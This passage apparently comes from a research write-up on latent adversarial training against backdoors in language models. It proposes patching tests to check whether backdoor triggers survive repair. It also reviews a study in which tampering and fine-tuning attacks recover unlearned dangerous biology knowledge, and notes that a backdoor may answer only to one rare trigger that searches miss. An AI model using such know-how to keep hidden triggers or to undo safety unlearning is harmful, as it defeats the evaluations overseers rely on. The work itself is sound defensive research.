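| Original trigger | Keeps at least the outside part's earlier share of its effect | Keeps much less than that |
| Part of $\Delta$ outside $A$ | Still produces the behavior | No longer produces it |
| Held-out triggers | Some still work | Nearly all weaken |
| Smallest working perturbation | Smaller than in the clean model at some layers | Similar to the clean model |

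Different patterns can converge at later layers, so low geometric coverage at the attacked layer is not evidence against the shared-features view. Researchers should therefore repeat the patching test at later layers, with $A$ spanned by the changes the attacks cause there. If the patterns converge in the middle of the network, the inside part's share of the effect should rise sharply at that point. A share that stayed low until the last few layers would be evidence for separate patterns.

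Models in which the outside part alone produces the behavior before LAT would be the most informative, because the trigger can then work in a way that the attacks did not find. One such model would be weak evidence, but a few dozen backdoors with different behaviors and planting methods could show whether LAT usually stops the outside part from producing the behavior.

### Latent attacks as predictors of other failures

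A new latent search is most useful if its success predicts failures on real inputs. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget dangerous biology. They used five attacks that search for prompts and six that change activations or weights. Models more vulnerable to latent attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to the best prompt attack, which none of them had encountered in training.

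The success rates of the 11 attacks largely rose and fell together, and three factors accounted for 89% of the variation. However, only the fine-tuning attacks reliably did better than the best prompt attack. Latent attacks could help rank models by vulnerability, but a failed latent attack would not rule out a successful prompt.

LAT did not clearly help on this benchmark. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores about 0.25 and the original model scored 0.70. RMU is one of the two unlearning methods that Sheshadri and colleagues combined with LAT.

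| Training | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The attacks raised accuracy by similar amounts with and without LAT. Che and colleagues also found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods. It would therefore be useful to add a short round of fine-tuning to the test after LAT, and to fine-tune the clean model the same way for comparison.

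None of these models had backdoors, and the correlation may be weaker for models that do. Search methods can often find prompts that recover suppressed knowledge, but a backdoor may respond only to one string that a search is unlikely to find. Researchers need to try the held-out triggers even if every latent attack on a repaired model fails.
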